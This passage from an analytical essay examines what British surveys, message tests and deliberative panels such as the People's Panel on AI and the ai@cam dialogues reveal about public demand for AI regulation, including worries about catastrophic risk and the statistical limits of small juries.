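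This is weak evidence about what Britons want regulated, partly because the respondents were American. The test also looked for messages that would move people to act, for example by signing a petition, and that depends on the writing as well as the subject. Each theme had only three messages, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so people weren't rejecting every large-scale danger. Focus groups also suggested that people who care deeply about jobs rarely connect the risk to their own job with politics and often think it is up to them to retrain, so their worry may not produce much demand for a law.

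Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms so that the public cares enough about AI to demand rules on its wider risks. They don't argue that catastrophic risk should wait, but they think extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. If they are right, people seldom raise catastrophic risk partly because it is hard to think about, so their silence is weaker evidence of whether they would want protection from it.

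The main argument against setting priorities by salience is that people rarely think of unfamiliar risks, and what they do think of depends on the news. When ONS added industrial action to its issues question in December 2022, during a wave of strikes, 44% called it important. By autumn 2026, only 10% did.

But news coverage alone doesn't seem to be enough. The share of people whose first thought was survival, 18%, didn't grow between May 2023 and the week of the summit. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicised warnings about extinction, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Salience may depend more on events that people can picture happening to someone they know than on experts' predictions. If so, few people might raise catastrophic risk unprompted until something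 went badly wrong, and its low salience would be a poor reason to delay regulation.

### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, some participants saw five headlines about existential threats, others saw five about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

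Britons took part in only one of the experiments, in May 2024, when they made up 1,500 of the 3,000 participants. That experiment came closest to finding that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. Participants who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The effect did not reappear among 4,800 Americans the following month, so it may well have been chance. But the article gives no separate estimate for Britons, and the evidence against distraction is somewhat weaker for them than for Americans.

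The American participants in that last experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi named both kinds of risk, so forgetting about existential risk can't be the whole reason people put everyday harms first. But Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, and a person can think extinction is unlikely by the mid-2030s and still want rules against it now.

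A person can worry about both fraud and extinction, but the two concerns may still compete for the government's attention because Parliament has time for only a limited number of bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that these experiments leave open how extinction warnings affect funding and regulatory attention.

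## What deliberative panels show about the rules the public wants

The People's Panel on AI, which met in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, made seven recommendations, none of which mentioned extinction. This is weak evidence that people lose interest in catastrophic risk once they know more about AI, because the panel had only 11 members and the organisers chose what they learned about.

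Connected by Data, which Computer Weekly describes as an advocacy group, organised the panel. The group campaigns for people to have more say over data and AI. In written evidence to Parliament, it called for stronger regulation of AI, including a right for affected people and communities to take part in governing the technology.

### Four days at the AI Fringe

The Sortition Foundation sent details of the panel to an opt-in list of potential participants. More than 490 people expressed an interest, and the foundation selected 12 of them in a balanced lottery. The 12 came from across England and were aged between 22 and 70 (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). Some felt able to explain how AI works, and others were completely new to the subject. Eleven of them completed the process.

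The panel members started with a two-hour video call and then spent four days in London, mostly around the AI Fringe, a series of events that ran alongside the Summit. The first day began with familiar uses of AI, such as social media and smart speakers (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*). Members then heard Nick Clegg of Meta speak and attended a session on the debate about AI safety. On the second day they tried out ChatGPT and talked to scientists who use AI in health and education. On the third they went to sessions on work and democracy, watched recordings of the Summit's closing plenary, and questioned four experts from government, research and philanthropy. They wrote their recommendations on the last morning and presented them that afternoon.

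By the end of the third day, members had discussed AI for "six or so hours", according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). They apparently spent much more of the week listening than deliberating. They recommended:

1. a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south included
2. a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, informed by researchers, civil society and industry
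3. public education about AI's opportunities and its risks, such as addiction to social media
4. training and support for people whose work AI changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into
5. a continuing national conversation about AI, in which the panel would keep a role
6. an inclusive effort to work out how AI can serve human needs
7. transparency at all times, for example through an equivalent of an aircraft's black box that investigators could open when something went wrong

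The list is rather general, and members seem to have taken a harder line on regulation in their discussions. Connected by Data edited a chapter on the panel in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report by Milltown Partners, the company that ran the Fringe. According to the chapter, members wanted binding laws with penalties and asked why the UK wasn't developing stronger ones when the European Union was. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, Davies (2023) lists several red lines that members discussed, including the abuse of personal data, profiling that undermines equality, and the use of AI in place of judges and jurors.

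The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, funded an independent evaluator to follow the panel. On the third day the evaluator praised the organisers' flexibility and said the project was "really pushing the boundaries of public deliberation". That praise is fair for an event that Connected by Data had organised in six weeks, but it doesn't show whether another 11 people would have reached the same conclusions. The evaluator was also not entirely detached, since the job included helping the organisers adjust as they went, and the institute had a seat on the panel's advisory group.

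### What members said about catastrophic risk

Members did raise catastrophic risk. Before they travelled to London, they wanted to know how safe AI is and whether it could get into the wrong hands. When they reviewed the Summit on the last day, they said they were glad that the Bletchley Declaration, the statement issued there, recognised the importance of safety, and they liked the comparisons with nuclear and airline safety. But Davies reports that they wanted to hear more about practical safety systems to deal with AI as "a possible weapon of mass destruction". That sounds more like a worry about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control. Still, these members thought a Summit devoted to the most advanced AI had been too vague about how to prevent a catastrophe, a concern that is not apparent from their recommendations.

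The organisers gave panel members less help with extinction risk than with other subjects. Connected by Data (2024) recounts that the Fringe's founders wanted to discuss AI's effects on society now "rather than purely existential harms". The same article calls some members' initial worries about robots taking over uninformed. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies, who led Connected by Data's work, argue that describing AI as new, complex or at the frontier makes it harder for people to question how they want to use it. That is a good reason to begin with smart speakers, but this approach also makes the panel a poor test of what people would think after hearing the best case for and against taking extinction seriously.

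Members became more hopeful as the week went on, and Tennison and Davies think this was because members learned what AI couldn't do. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, Davies (2023) describes members' surprise that ChatGPT had no information about events after January 2022 and still named Boris Johnson as prime minister. Today's chatbots can look such things up, so a panel using current systems would learn about different limits and might end up more worried.

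### Dialogues about public services

In September 2024 ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, held day-long dialogues with 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge. Participants discussed how AI could help with four of the new government's "missions", on health, education, crime and energy. At the end they considered what needed to happen for AI to be developed for public benefit, a question that assumes it will be developed.

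*AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports that participants wanted independent regulators who could enforce restrictions, clear responsibility for mistakes, and a way to use public services without AI. They also wanted laws to limit technology companies' influence over those services. Many had brought up job losses at the start of the day. Harris and colleagues say the conversation moved away from job losses because the organisers had asked about understaffed services, where AI looks more like help than competition.

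Participants also typed in one concern about AI at the start of the day and another at the end. About ten of the 52 opening answers were about jobs, and about five were about AI getting out of control or taking over. Of the 47 closing answers, only two or three were about jobs, while four were still about AI taking over. These numbers are very small, but a few people were worried about losing control of AI both before and after a day spent on hospitals and schools, and none of the safeguards in the report deals with that worry. One participant in Cambridge, though, called fears of a robot takeover "a distraction" from the power of big companies.

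Nesta, a British innovation foundation, chose a much narrower subject. In May and June 2025 it brought together 144 people in 18 workshops to assess Consult, a government tool that uses AI to analyse responses to public consultations. *The AI Social Readiness process* explains that staff worked with an independent expert to assess the tool against a standard list of risks, and used the results to decide what participants' briefing videos should cover. Participants then discussed the tool and voted on which safety measures mattered most. This is a sensible way to find out whether people would accept Consult, but it was unlikely to produce a view on superintelligence.

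### A survey with a similar agenda

If panels talk about everyday harms because of what their organisers ask, a survey that asks about the same things should give similar results. NatCen's survey of late 2024, carried out for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, did give similar results. It asked about eight specific uses of AI, including facial recognition in policing, cancer scans, welfare assessments, driverless cars and chatbots, but not superintelligence. The researchers chose specific uses because they thought that surveys treating AI as a single thing miss how far people's views depend on what it is used for.

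The results in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* look much more like the panels' conclusions than like YouGov's 75%.

| What panel members asked for | Closest result in the survey |
|---|---|
| Regulation with real consequences | 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product |
| People, not AI, in charge of important decisions | 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives |
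| Transparency | 61% would be more comfortable with AI if they could find out how it had reached a decision about them |
| A role for citizens in governing AI | 50% did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% did |

Panels and surveys can therefore agree when they cover the same topics, which suggests that the agenda explains more of the gap than the method does. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the survey also differed from the panels in its date, wording and fixed lists of answers. A panel that spent several days on superintelligence would show whether people still shared the views of YouGov's respondents after hearing the evidence, but Connected by Data, ai@cam and Nesta all set other agendas.

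The survey's best-known result is that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. NatCen summarises this as support for laws regulating AI, but the question was about comfort, and someone could want a law without expecting to feel any better. When the survey asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58% named an independent regulator and the same share named the companies that develop it. This need not conflict with the ai@cam participants' low trust in technology companies, because people can hold a company responsible precisely because they don't trust it.

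The 88% is also compatible with concern about catastrophe, because a power to stop seriously harmful products would apply to a dangerous superintelligence as well as to a faulty welfare system. The figure is almost the same as the 87% in ControlAI's poll who wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

### What a group of 11 can miss

Suppose that 10% of the public holds some view, and that a lottery picks 11 people from the whole population. Each person has a 90% chance of not holding the view, so the chance that nobody in the group holds it is

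0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (11 times) = 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

or 31%. There is another 38% chance that exactly one person holds it. More than two times in three, then, the view would have at most one supporter, who would have to win over ten other people to get it into the recommendations. With 40 people, as at ai@cam, the chance that nobody holds it falls to about 1.5%.

This matters for a minority view, such as the belief that AI is among the most likely causes of extinction, which 9% of people volunteered to Elsey and Moss, but it can't explain the absence of a view that most people hold. If 75% of the public are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, the chance that 11 people picked at random are all unconcerned is about one in four million. Some members of the People's Panel were almost certainly "somewhat concerned" in YouGov's sense, and either nobody asked them about it or they didn't think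 it deserved one of the seven places.

A single small jury is an unreliable way to find out whether the public supports a ban on superintelligence, even if the jurors vote on it directly. If 60% of the public supports a ban, as ControlAI's poll found, supporters would still be in the minority in about a quarter of random groups of 11.

These sums assume a random draw from the whole population, but the People's Panel chose its members by lottery from people who had joined a list and then said they were interested. The lottery could balance their age, background and knowledge of AI, but not whatever made them want to spend four days discussing it. The ai@cam dialogues used professional recruiters, who paid participants £180 and asked in advance how hopeful they were about AI to include a range of views. That probably helped, although people who dislike group discussions would still have declined.

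### Why panels ask for more panels

Self-selection and the organisers' influence probably both affected what the People's Panel said about participation. Its second and fifth recommendations ask for a bigger public role, and the first would give citizens seats on a global body. Connected by Data also campaigns for public participation. Tennison and Davies report that one task they set the panel was to imagine how people might be involved in future decisions about AI. Members had also attended a Fringe session on the public's voice in AI, so it is unsurprising that they recommended more participation.

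The same thing happened at the Edinburgh stakeholder assembly in 2026, whose report recommends that the UK government create a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI. Oliver Escobar, a professor of public policy and democratic innovation, designed the Edinburgh assembly. The University of Edinburgh supports the recommendation with a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into the government's decisions about AI. The survey is better evidence than the assembly's own recommendation because its respondents hadn't just spent a day deliberating. But some of the 60% might prefer being heard by their MP to having a citizens' assembly. A permanent assembly might also never discuss superintelligence, depending on who set its agenda.

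### Reasons and percentages

Supporters of deliberation don't claim that a panel can replace a survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of mostly British research, says that surveys show how widely people hold a view and how it changes, but capture immediate reactions and are less suited to explaining them. Panels can produce conclusions that people have reasoned through after hearing evidence, which the review considers particularly important for complex or contested subjects. Octavia Reeve, one of its authors, also advised the People's Panel. At an event about the panel, she called deliberation a "high power" process and surveys "low power", but accepted that there is a place for both.

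Data sharing is a good example of what panels can add. In the Ada–Turing survey, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with companies to train AI. A minister could infer from this that caution is needed, but not which kinds of sharing to allow. The ai@cam participants wanted a ban on using personal data from public services for commercial gain, but many accepted more sharing within a service where it helped the public, for example to speed up decisions in medical emergencies. Some thought that tackling fuel poverty mattered more than keeping all energy data confidential. Nobody knows what share of the country would agree, but a civil servant could start drafting rules from these answers.

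A panel on superintelligence could likewise ask members what proof of safety they would accept, who should judge that proof, and what they would give up to get it. The polls on a ban leave these questions open. The panel's conclusions would deserve weight only if its members had heard strong speakers on both sides. Other panels would also need to repeat the exercise to show that the result didn't depend on one group or organiser.

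A fairly small group of organisations has so far done much of this work on AI in Britain. The research company Hopkins Van Mil facilitated both the People's Panel and the ai@cam dialogues, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public was a partner in both. The Ada Lovelace Institute supported the panel, wrote the evidence review and co-ran the survey. Agreement among these projects is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason as agreement between two ControlAI polls.

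The survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a research project that also funded participatory work led by community organisations. *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, by two of the project's researchers, Oman and Cannizzaro, reviewed around 350 pieces of evidence on public attitudes to AI and found disagreement over methods and theories. They don't take sides and are more concerned with who gets asked, about what, and whether the research includes the people AI is likely to affect most. By that standard the Ada–Turing survey has a clear advantage over a panel of 11, because it recruited extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds. It could then report, for instance, that 57% of Black people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public.

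Even organisations that favour deliberation use surveys when they want to show that government policy differs from what the public wants. Parker (2025) uses survey research in *Great (public) expectations* to make the Ada Lovelace Institute's case for binding controls on AI. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports another of the institute's polls, in which 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. ControlAI also uses polls to argue for its proposed ban. Both organisations need percentages because they are making claims about what most people want.
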